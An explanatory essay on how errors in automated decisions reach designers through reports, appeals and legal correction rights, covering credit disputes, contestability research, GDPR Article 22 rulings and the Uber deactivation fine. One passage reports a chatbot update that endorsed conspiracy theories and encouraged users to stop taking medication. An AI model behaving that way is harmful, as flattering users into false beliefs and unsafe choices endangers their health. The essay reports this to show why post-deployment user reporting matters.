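# User reports, appeals and the right to correct AI decisions: how errors found in use reach the people who design the system

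## What are feedback channels and correction rights, and how do they differ?

A feedback channel is a way for people to tell an organisation that its AI system has gone wrong, such as a complaints form or a button beside a chatbot's answer. A correction right is a person's entitlement to have an organisation correct wrong data or a wrong decision about them. The two overlap in practice, since one letter to a bank can both complain about its software and demand a new decision. They differ in the duties they place on the organisation. A company may collect feedback and do nothing with it, but an organisation that owes someone a correction has to review their case and, if they are right, correct the data or decision.

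### Who can change what

The *affected person* is someone a system makes a decision about, or someone harmed by its output, even if they never use it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system on people, such as a bank, an employer or a public agency. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system, called the "provider" in European Union law. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both deployer and developer, but many deployers buy or rent their systems and cannot change the inner workings.

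Suppose a lender's system refuses a woman a loan because her credit file lists an old debt as unpaid, although she repaid it. The lender bought the system from a software company. The file comes from a credit bureau, which collects people's borrowing histories and sells reports on them, and the bureau got the entry from the earlier creditor.

The borrower can change none of this herself. She can only send her receipt to somebody. The lender can reverse the refusal or lower the score it requires of applicants, but it cannot edit the bureau's file. The developer can change how heavily the system weighs an old debt, but it cannot grant the loan and may never learn that the borrower exists. Only the bureau can correct the file, and only the earlier creditor can correct the records the entry came from.

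A 2006 report by the US Federal Reserve described how a credit dispute usually proceeds. The consumer writes to the credit bureau, which forwards the dispute to the company that supplied the entry. That company investigates and replies, and the bureau reviews the reply and tells the consumer the result. Neither the lender that refused the loan nor the developer of its system is part of this process. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version of this difficulty, the "many hands problem". When a chain of organisations has contributed to an output, someone who contests it may not know whom to address or which of them has to answer.

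### Reports and appeals

A *report* is a message that something went wrong. Anyone can send one, including a bystander or an employee, without asking for a decision to be changed. An *appeal* is a request that an organisation reconsider a particular decision. If the borrower clicks "something is wrong with this result" in the lender's app, she has made a report, and the lender can close it by simply thanking her. Sending her receipt and asking the lender to look at her application again would be an appeal, which stays open until someone with the power to make a new decision has done so.

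Some errors cannot be appealed because no decision has been made. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron describes one such case in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In 2005, Florida's online form for public assistance made applicants choose their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative seeking benefits on a child's behalf. The form was the only way to apply and agency staff could not overrule it, so these relatives could not apply at all, contrary to state law. Without an application, there was no refusal to appeal. The agency agreed to fix the form only when it settled a lawsuit. Similarly, a user who gets false medical information from a chatbot can report the answer but cannot appeal it, because the chatbot has made no decision about the user.

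Appeal also differs from *recourse*, the change a person could make in their own situation to get a different decision next time. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) distinguish changing the inputs to a decision, which is recourse, from opposing a decision one considers faulty, which is appeal. A lender offers recourse when it tells a refused applicant to pay off her debts and try again. This is sensible advice for someone who owes money, but it is useless to the borrower in the example because she has already paid off her debts.

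### Correcting the case and correcting the design

A *case correction* fixes one decision about one person. For example, a credit bureau deletes a wrong entry, the lender runs the application again, and the borrower gets her loan. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau must correct or delete an entry that proves wrong and, if the borrower asks, notify recent recipients of her report. The provision does not require the lender to reopen the application, so she may have to ask the bureau to correct her record and separately ask the lender to reconsider.

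A *design correction* changes the data, model, threshold, rule or interface so that the same error does not recur. Suppose the earlier creditor's regular data feed to the bureau drops the final payment whenever a customer repays early. The borrower's appeal corrects only her own file, so the next customer who repays early gets the same false entry, and perhaps the same refusal. Each dispute looks like an isolated mistake to the clerk who handles it. Somebody has to compare many reports to notice that the errors all come from one creditor, and then needs a way to reach the people who run the feed.

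Correcting an individual decision does not guarantee that anyone corrects the rule behind it. In an extreme case in Colorado, according to Citron, programmers embedded more than nine hundred incorrect rules in the state's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but the state's notes on the repair date from March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers typed fictitious data into the system to get around its errors in individual cases, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, but the faulty rules stayed in place.

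It is also easy to fix a system without correcting its past decisions. If the creditor fixes its feed, new customers will avoid the error, but the people whom lenders refused last year will stay refused unless someone goes back to find them.

### Where the idea comes from

In the United States, correction rights began with credit files, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Under the Act's earlier wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, a credit bureau that received a dispute had to reinvestigate "within a reasonable period of time", unless it had reasonable grounds to think the dispute frivolous. It also had to delete any item that proved inaccurate or that it could no longer verify. In 1996 Congress replaced the vague period with a thirty-day deadline. In 2003 it went beyond correcting individual files and added a modest way to monitor the bureaus themselves, by requiring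 a federal agency to compile complaints about the nationwide bureaus, send each one to the bureau concerned, and report to Congress every year.

*The Scored Society*, an article on automated scoring, points out that credit law focuses on credit history and leaves aside how a score is calculated from the data. A borrower can dispute an unpaid debt on her record, but she has much less recourse if the record is accurate and she objects to the weight the system gives it.

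European law started from the decision instead. In November 1977 the French Senate amended a bill on computing and civil liberties, the *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (Sénat, 1977), whose second article barred courts from basing a judgment of human conduct on automated profiling. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the roots of a rule in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive to the resulting French act of 1978. The rule gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of such things as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission justified it by arguing that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that officials may give too much weight to a machine's result because it looks objective.

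On Bygrave's reading, this did not reach very far into the design. If a person objected successfully, the organisation had to review critically the criteria behind the decision, but it did not have to change them. A lender, for example, could review how its system treats old debts and decide to leave it as it was. The directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, lists among its safeguards a right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

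Citron gave an early account of why automated decisions blur the line between deciding single cases and making general rules. Twentieth-century American administrative law had separated the two, requiring agencies to give a person notice and a hearing when deciding their case, and to consult the public when making a rule for everybody. An automated benefits system decides cases and makes rules at the same time, because it applies rules as programmers have written them, and programmers alter rules, usually unintentionally, when they translate them into code. An error in one claimant's case may therefore come from a coded rule that affects thousands of people.

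American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit. Citron argued that this test handles software badly, because working out a system's logic is a large one-time expense, while the benefit accumulates over every later decision. In her example, a child's Medicaid stops abruptly. Calling experts to examine the software would look extravagant for one child's benefits, but reasonable if they found a distorted rule whose repair would prevent errors in thousands of other cases. According to a later article summarised by The Living Library, government systems have kept many of the same faults since, and in some cases the faults have worsened.

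Researchers who design software have studied this question as *contestability*, the property of a system that lets people challenge its decisions and have the challenge change something. They first considered challenges by professionals. Tad Hirsch and colleagues wrote in 2017 about machine-learning tools that support experts' decisions, and *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes that work from the design of systems that can be contested by the people they make decisions about. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argued for "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life. In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues defined contestable AI as open and responsive to human dispute and intervention throughout its lifecycle, a definition that Balayn and colleagues adopt.

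This is a wider demand than a right of appeal, and some evidence suggests that affected people want it. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and asked each to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged their home as an illegal holiday rental. The interviewees wanted to talk to the officials responsible, get support from others in the same position, and have somebody answer for the process as a whole. The city had not put the system into use, so the interviews record what people think they would need and cannot show what they would do. Students in the United Kingdom raised a similar demand in a real case in 2020, when an algorithm helped to set their school grades. Balayn and colleagues recall that some of them carried signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me", which objected to the method rather than to any one grade.

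### Why testing leaves errors for others to find

Citron thinks agencies should try much harder to catch errors before release. She proposes that independent policy experts write hypothetical cases, some routine and some unusual, each with a known right answer, and that agencies run them before launch, during implementation and whenever policy changes. Finding a defect this way is cheaper than uncovering it afterwards, one case at a time. She blames many of the problems with Colorado's system on its contractors' failure to test it adequately before it went live. She accepts, however, that such tests cannot cover every situation.

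Part of the reason is that there are too many possible cases to test. A benefits system combines income, age, household, disability, immigration status and other factors, and nobody can check every combination. A chatbot has to cope with whatever people type. Someone also has to think of each test case. A designer who hasn't thought of an aunt applying on behalf of her nephew leaves her out of the menu, and may well leave her out of the tests too. Bringing in outsiders to write the cases helps, but they overlook cases too.

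The refused loan shows a harder limit of testing. The lender's system would pass its tests because its designers intended it to refuse applicants whose files show an unpaid debt. The error is in the file, and the developer has no independent knowledge of who has repaid whom. The borrower has the proof. A test passed at launch is also little help in detecting a feed that breaks a year later because the creditor has changed its accounting software. Better testing would have prevented many of the problems in Colorado, but it would not have found the error in this borrower's file.

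Some errors will come to light only through the people they hurt. Any procedure for hearing from those people should be judged on whether it corrects their results and whether it leads to changes in the system. If a lender overturned every mistaken refusal on appeal but never traced the errors to the data feed that caused them, borrowers who appealed would get the right result, but the lender would keep wrongly refusing others who didn't appeal.

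## Why should affected people have the power to correct errors?

An organisation that wants to find its system's errors has an obvious reason to listen to the people it makes decisions about, but it is less obvious why those people should have any power over what happens next. A suggestion box would collect many of the same facts and cost less than a right that obliges somebody to reopen a case. Arguments for the right appeal to accuracy, personal autonomy, the accountability of organisations and democratic consent. Each argument has weak points, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

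### What the affected person knows

The Red Cross rejected Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job after a background report listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. ChoicePoint, the company that supplied the report, had confused Taylor, who had no criminal history, with another Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint had the Arkansas woman's address and Social Security number, which would have distinguished the two women, but did not use them in its "instant" reports. Taylor could see the mistake at once because she knew she had never faced the charge.

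The refused borrower was in the same position, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that a wrong decision can come from something other than a machine-learning model's internal logic. People also find errors that nobody had thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem beforehand and withdrew the update about a week later.

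People tend to report decisions that go against them, whether or not those decisions are wrong. A borrower whose file wrongly omits a debt has no reason to complain when she gets her loan, while a refused applicant has a reason to call the refusal a mistake even when it is sound. Dai and colleagues accept that reports are one-sided by design, that some may be too noisy or biased to use, and that many people will not report if they find it burdensome or do not know they can. The accuracy argument for letting people correct errors is therefore stronger when the person can produce proof, such as a receipt or an identity document, than when she only thinks the result looks wrong.

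Taylor's later experience suggests that listening to affected people may not be enough. ChoicePoint refused to correct the error, saying it could not alter its sources, so the next business to order an instant report would get the same false charge. Taylor soon found at least ten other companies supplying inaccurate reports about her. One of them, PublicData.com, had a stated policy of not modifying its records when told of a mistake. Both companies had heard from Taylor, who was best placed to know the truth, and neither changed the record. The false charge presumably harmed her far more than it harmed them.

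Relying on what affected people know also means relying on their labour. Taylor had to chase each company separately. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a thesis that includes the Amsterdam holiday-rental interviews, reports that many interviewees objected to this work on principle. They wanted the right to contest a decision, but they thought it unfair to have to deal with the system's errors and agreed that correcting them was not their responsibility. A few wanted compensation for their time. One wanted the city's employees to contest the result themselves before sending anybody a letter.

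The work of correcting errors can fall hardest on the people least able to do it. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) describes two government systems that wrongly accused people on a large scale. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare payments with tax records, and in 2016 the government removed human oversight from it. It often calculated debts from averaged income, without properly assessing what the person had earned in the period concerned. In the Netherlands, a system for checking childcare benefits wrongly accused up to 26,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2019, and it treated a second nationality as one sign of possible fraud. Both schemes harmed poor and marginalised people, who are less likely to challenge a government and may be unable to risk the cost of a legal case. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders,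 cites earlier research in which people who did sue lacked documentation of the system, struggled to persuade courts to hear them and had no recognised expertise.

Taking the right away would not relieve anyone of this burden, because a parent wrongly accused of fraud would still face the demand for money and would have no way to dispute it. The objection is, however, a reason not to use appeals as a substitute for checking. One Amsterdam interviewee proposed that the city contact anyone the system flagged to explain and discuss the reasons before issuing any warning. If the flag proved mistaken, the reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again.

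People affected by a decision may need others to help them contest it. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) imagine a hospital patient on a morphine drip whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment because the insurer has classed it as "non-routine". The patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day, and the bills may bankrupt them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that family and friends must be able to contest the label on the patient's behalf, and that similar cases will be common among children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

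### Plans that depend on other people's decisions

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's main argument is about planning. Suppose somebody needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If a lender refuses the loan, the whole plan fails. They cite a study from New Jersey, where the state often suspends driving licences for reasons unrelated to safe driving. Of the people who lost their licences, 42% said they had also lost their jobs. Of those, 45% could not find another job, and 88% of those who found one earned less.

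On this view, a person who gets a good decision still needs to be able to count on reversing a bad one. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a "robust" good, which delivers some benefit across a range of possible circumstances as well as in the actual ones. In his example, a friend would still favour you if your luck changed. The power to reverse harmful decisions is robust in the same way, because even someone who never uses it can train for a job or take out a loan without fearing that one clerical error will undo her plans.

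Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this power "recourse", a term they use to include appeals. A refused applicant may not know whether to appeal or to change her own situation until she learns what the lender believed about her. They therefore propose a notice listing the changes to her profile that would have produced a favourable decision. The notice would also tell her whom to contact if her profile should already show those changes, and otherwise give her a deadline for making them. A borrower who had already repaid an old debt would see "debt repaid" on the list and know that the lender had the facts wrong.

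The argument also has a version based on dignity, for readers who do not judge a practice by its consequences. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. People exercise that capacity largely through long-term plans, so the power to correct errors protects it too.

Automated systems now affect almost everything people do, so this argument could seem to justify too much. Philosophers who derive a right to correct false information from autonomy have therefore limited it to cases that meet three conditions. The system must have restricted what the person can do, its effects must bear heavily on a significant part of her life, and correcting the information must help to undo or soften those effects. These conditions cover Taylor's background report but not a streaming service's choice of songs. The person's claim is stronger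 if the system purports to judge something she is responsible for, such as a crime, but weightier considerations can still override it.

To correct an error, a person needs to see the information behind the decision. In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted to move him into her apartment. The manager of the complex had a company called CoreLogic screen him, and it reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record. Mikhail had no convictions, but the manager refused him. The report gave no date, offence or outcome, so Arroyo, unlike Taylor, did not know which charge she had to disprove.

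Arroyo eventually learned the reasons, but too late for them to be of much use. Some philosophers hold that people in her position are still owed an explanation, because they need to make sense of what happened to them as well as act on it. This supports a right to be told the reasons, but a right to have the decision changed rests on the further premise that changing it would still do some good. The argument from autonomy therefore depends on when the correction comes. If it arrives after the Red Cross has hired someone else, it protects Taylor's next application but does little for the plan she had already made.

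Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also warn that offering someone an overly burdensome route to a better decision suggests that they have only themselves to blame if they do not take it. Their example is a would-be pilot who can qualify only by having risky eye surgery. An appeal that costs more than the person can afford likewise suggests that they are to blame for not appealing.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

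The case for accountability is about the organisation rather than the person's plans. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions, and proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist, can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

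Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress even though they cannot punish anybody. Consequences include fines, bad publicity and a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision.

An appeal to an outside body can meet much of this definition. If the refused borrower takes her case to an ombudsman who can demand the lender's reasons, question them and reverse the refusal, the lender must explain itself to a forum and faces a consequence if the refusal is reversed. Often, though, the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision, so in Bovens's terms the actor serves as its own forum. According to a 2021 article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation points to an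 internal review. The law professor Margot Kaminski, quoted in the article, doubts that a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide adequate process and fair results.

Secrecy can also prevent people from questioning a decision. The same article describes a 2014 case in which seven Houston teachers and their union challenged the use of an algorithmic performance score to end teachers' contracts. The company behind the score treated its equations, source code and assumptions as trade secrets, so the teachers could not tell how it had calculated their results. They had to go to court to have their complaint heard, where they argued successfully that they could not "meaningfully challenge" their dismissals and that this breached their constitutional right to due process.

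Even a well-run appeal examines only a small part of the organisation's conduct. The reviewer has to decide whether one refusal was right, and need not consider whether the lender should have bought the system or noticed that one creditor's records were unreliable. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a fuller description of accountability by the scholar Olsen, which includes establishing facts and "assigning causality and responsibility". The borrower's receipt establishes that the entry was false but not who was responsible for it, and once she has her loan she has little reason to keep asking.

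Consequences may also fall on someone other than the organisation that made the error. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, which counts as a consequence under Bovens's definition. But according to Collins and colleagues, no cabinet member was held individually accountable, and the tax office was deemed immune from prosecution.

### Consent after release

As Colorado's benefits system showed, correcting single cases can leave a faulty rule in place. Dai and colleagues point out that established safety-reporting systems in other fields look for patterns across incidents, because fixing each incident has limited value. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of trust and safety professionals, lists as one benefit of appeals that they show how well users understand a platform's policies, which can help the platform explain them better. But a platform that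 treats unsuccessful appeals as signs of confused users could miss the ones that expose a bad policy.

Dai and colleagues also give a political reason for letting people act together. Researchers on "democratic" AI have mostly studied how the public might shape a system during development, much as voters shape a government at an election. Dai and colleagues consider this analogy incomplete. In the tradition of Locke and Rousseau, a government needs the consent of the governed for as long as it holds power, and citizens must be able to withdraw that consent. By the same reasoning, people affected by an AI system should be able to object to what it does after release, and their objections should have some effect. To make this possible, they propose aggregated reporting, which pools individual reports to judge the system as a whole.

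In 2020, British students protested against grades assigned by an algorithm. Critics complained that the students had no process for appealing, but after the protests the authorities scrapped the grades in favour of teachers' assessments. This corrected the design of the grading system, so it also replaced the grades of students who had never protested.

The Amsterdam interviewees generally wanted to clear up their own cases first, and thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. One said that people might form a consortium if several of them received the same letter, but that someone who was the only one in their social circle to get it would not start by trying to discredit the system. This seems sensible, since a single error is weak evidence about a system. To challenge it as a group, people need some way of finding out about one another.

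The comparison with government is rough, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. A dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to a competitor more easily than a citizen can change countries. The comparison fits better where people have no choice of system, as with Taylor and ChoicePoint or Arroyo and CoreLogic.

A collective can also overlook the individual. If a lender's system treats ninety-nine borrowers well and one badly, their pooled reports will probably make the system look good, but the hundredth borrower will still need her own case corrected. Dai and colleagues leave open whether aggregated reporting would strengthen marginalised groups or only a generic public. They also acknowledge that developers need not fix what the reports reveal, and that a company running its own channel may ignore the findings. By Bovens's definition, receiving more complaints does not make a company more accountable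 unless somebody can make it justify its response.

### Do appeals make people feel fairly treated?

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether appeals make people feel more fairly treated, as supporters often expect. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment testing several forms of appeal against unfavourable social media moderation decisions. Participants rated the decisions for fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, and none of the appeal designs led them to see the decisions as fairer.

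Yurrita Semperena's thesis contains a more encouraging result, which she first published with colleagues in 2023. They recruited 279 people online and analysed the answers of the 267 who passed at least one attention check. Each participant read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, a fictional applicant who had been refused a bank loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants saw an explanation of how each factor had counted and what would have changed the result, and some learned that a bank employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence decisions. In a third of the versions, Kim could not appeal. In another third, Kim could object and add information, and in the rest, Kim could ask a new human reviewer to make a new decision.

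The explanations improved participants' ratings of how fairly the bank had informed Kim, and both kinds of appeal improved their ratings of the procedure. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight of the original decision made the procedure seem fairer. But a later study in the thesis, which combined interviews with a large survey, found that human intervention had a positive effect. People's views of human intervention varied with who made the decisions, what type of model they used and where the data came from.

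Part of the benefit from appeals followed almost by definition from how procedural fairness was measured. The score averaged seven questions, and the appeal mainly affected the one about whether the decision could be corrected. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at an average of −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new reviewer. They rated Kim's influence over the outcome at −1.69, −1.21 and −1.30 in the same three cases. These breakdowns were exploratory, but they suggest that participants noticed the appeal and still thought Kim had little say.

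The two experiments may disagree because they concerned different kinds of decision. Participants in the loan study also judged a stranger's case and never saw the outcome of an appeal. Research with people who have used real appeals is less encouraging. In *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are (2025) studied users, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, who had tried to recover accounts or posts that the platforms had removed. She found loopholes in the appeals that made discrimination possible.

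The loan experiment also lends some support to the worry that offering appeals can make a bad system look respectable. Participants learned only that Kim could appeal, yet this raised their opinion of the procedure. That opinion was a stronger predictor of how fair they thought the whole process was than their opinion of the information. A bank might therefore earn some goodwill by announcing an appeal process, even if it rejected every appeal.

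Abolishing appeals would be a poor remedy, because it would also end the corrections that genuine appeals produce. It would be better to stop treating satisfaction as proof that an appeal works. Someone may feel well treated after a polite but mistaken refusal, or resent a slow review that gave her everything she was entitled to.

### Three tests of a correction right

A right to correction should change outcomes. When a person proves an error, the organisation holding the false information should correct it, and whoever relied on it should reconsider their decision while changing it can still help the person. Taylor could complain to ChoicePoint repeatedly, but that did not guarantee her a correction or a timely reconsideration.

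The affected person must also be able to use the right. Arroyo could not, because she did not know what the record was supposed to contain. Many of the people who discussed Amsterdam's system with Yurrita Semperena wanted an independent third party to help, even though they all had at least a bachelor's degree and were used to digital platforms. Reading the procedure will not always reveal such problems. It is better to compare the people who appeal with the people affected by errors. If a benefits system makes most of its mistakes about people with insecure immigration status and hardly any of them appeal, the low number of complaints is a reason for concern.

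Finally, someone must answer for the error. As well as reversing its mistaken refusals, a lender must explain them to somebody who can question it and act if the explanation is inadequate. If the fault lay in the earlier creditor's records, that creditor would have to answer for it too.

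## What can an affected person demand by law?

The refused borrower's legal rights depend on where she lives, what the decision was about and, in many places, whether a person took any real part in it. No single law guarantees her all three of a corrected result, a manageable procedure and an organisation that must answer for the error.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them and over some automated decisions, and the United Kingdom has its own version. The EU has since added the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get work through apps. The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but it has older laws on credit. Colorado and California have broader rules that take effect on 1 January 2027.

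| Law | When it applies | Explanation | Correction of data | Human review | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Significant decision resting solely on automated processing | The logic involved | Yes, under a separate article | Yes, if the automation relies on a contract or consent | One month to answer a request | Data protection authorities, courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Yes, under a separate article | Yes | One month to answer a data request | Data protection regulator, courts |
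| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Harmful decision using the output of certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No | None stated | National market surveillance authorities |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | Decision about a platform worker that a system makes or supports | Yes, in writing for the most serious decisions | Under the GDPR | Yes | Two weeks to answer a request for review | National authorities, courts |
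| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | Plain description of the decision and the system's role | Facts, but not scores or predictions | Where "commercially reasonable" | 30 days for the notice | State attorney general only |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision without human involvement | The system's logic and output, on request | Under the state's general privacy law | An appeal or an opt-out, with exceptions | 45 days to answer an access request | State privacy agency, attorney general |
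| US federal credit laws | Disputed credit file or refusal of credit | Specific reasons for a refusal | Yes | None required of the lender | 30 days, sometimes 45 | Federal and state agencies, consumers in court |

### Decisions resting "solely" on automation

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

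A European lender would probably argue that it needs automation to enter into loan contracts. The borrower could then insist that an employee look at her receipt. Other articles entitle her to a copy of her data and to the correction of false entries, whether or not a machine made the decision. None of this entitles her to the loan. The lender must consider her objection, but Article 22 sets no standard for weighing it and does not require the lender to look for other borrowers with the same false entry.

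It was also unclear for years which organisation had to answer an affected person's demands. In the SCHUFA case, a lender had turned down a German woman based on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. She asked the bureau to explain the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

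The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, only the lender would owe an explanation, and it generally did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The bureau, which did know, would owe nothing under Article 22. The ruling partly addresses the many hands problem by placing the duty on an organisation that can fulfil it. It leaves room for dispute about what "strongly" means when a lender also considers an applicant's income and savings.

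On 27 February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation would be close to the notice that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano proposed.

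If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. This kind of right would have helped Carmen Arroyo more than a bare invitation to appeal, because she could not tell what her son's criminal record was supposed to contain.

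### The Uber drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 began with a complaint in 2020. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint, which the association expanded in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU and its automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

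The Dutch authority examined deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. It suspended drivers flagged for, among other things, suspected unnecessary detours to raise the fare or suspected acceptance of trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the authority, to permanent removal. The authority found that nobody at Uber had assessed these cases before the software cut off the driver's income from the platform, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about how the system made decisions.

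In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies included human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation at all. This last claim contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings, and the appeal may have to settle the disagreement.

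Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, since in 2021 it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one reason and one year, and it leaves out drivers who lost a few days' income while the software had them flagged for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total.

Two earlier fines came out of the same complaint. In 2023 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €10 million, partly because, according to its decision, drivers could not easily find the data request form in the app. In 2024 it fined the company €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States. Uber is contesting both fines. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

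The drivers have gained less from the case than one might expect from the numbers. A regulator's fine does not go to the people who lost income, and the decision on deactivations came six years after the complaint. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation. The authority says Uber has stopped the practice. If Uber stopped in 2022, when the period under investigation ended, the fine cannot have been the reason, though the complaint and the investigation may have been.

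The case also depended on an organisation that could gather the drivers' complaints and pursue them for years. Few people could do this alone, and many do not know their rights. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a human to step in when a computer decides something about them.

### Two ways of loosening Article 22

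European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition. On their reading, Uber broke the law when it left the decision to software, even if no driver ever asked for a human. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a different approach in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would make clear that they may do so even where a human could have made the decision.

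This proposal is separate from the omnibus on the AI Act, which became law in July 2026. The wider package had not changed Article 22 by then. PPC Land still described the package as a proposal in late August, and Rijo's account in October gives Article 22 in its original form.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its rule. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed organisations to automate significant decisions in most cases without the special justification that the old rule generally required. Tighter limits apply when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must still give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British borrower who is refused a loan therefore has much the same remedies as a European one.

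That loss may seem small to a loan applicant who is willing to appeal. It matters more to the Uber drivers, whose income stopped at once. With only a right to human review afterwards, each driver would have been out of work until someone reviewed their case, and drivers who never asked for a review would have got nothing.

### Newer European rights

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think an organisation has broken the act complain to a national market surveillance authority, the type of regulator that polices unsafe products. Such a complaint is a report rather than an appeal, because the authority does not have to reopen anyone's case.

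Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for hiring, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human makes the final choice using the system's output. But it is only a right to an explanation, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide one.

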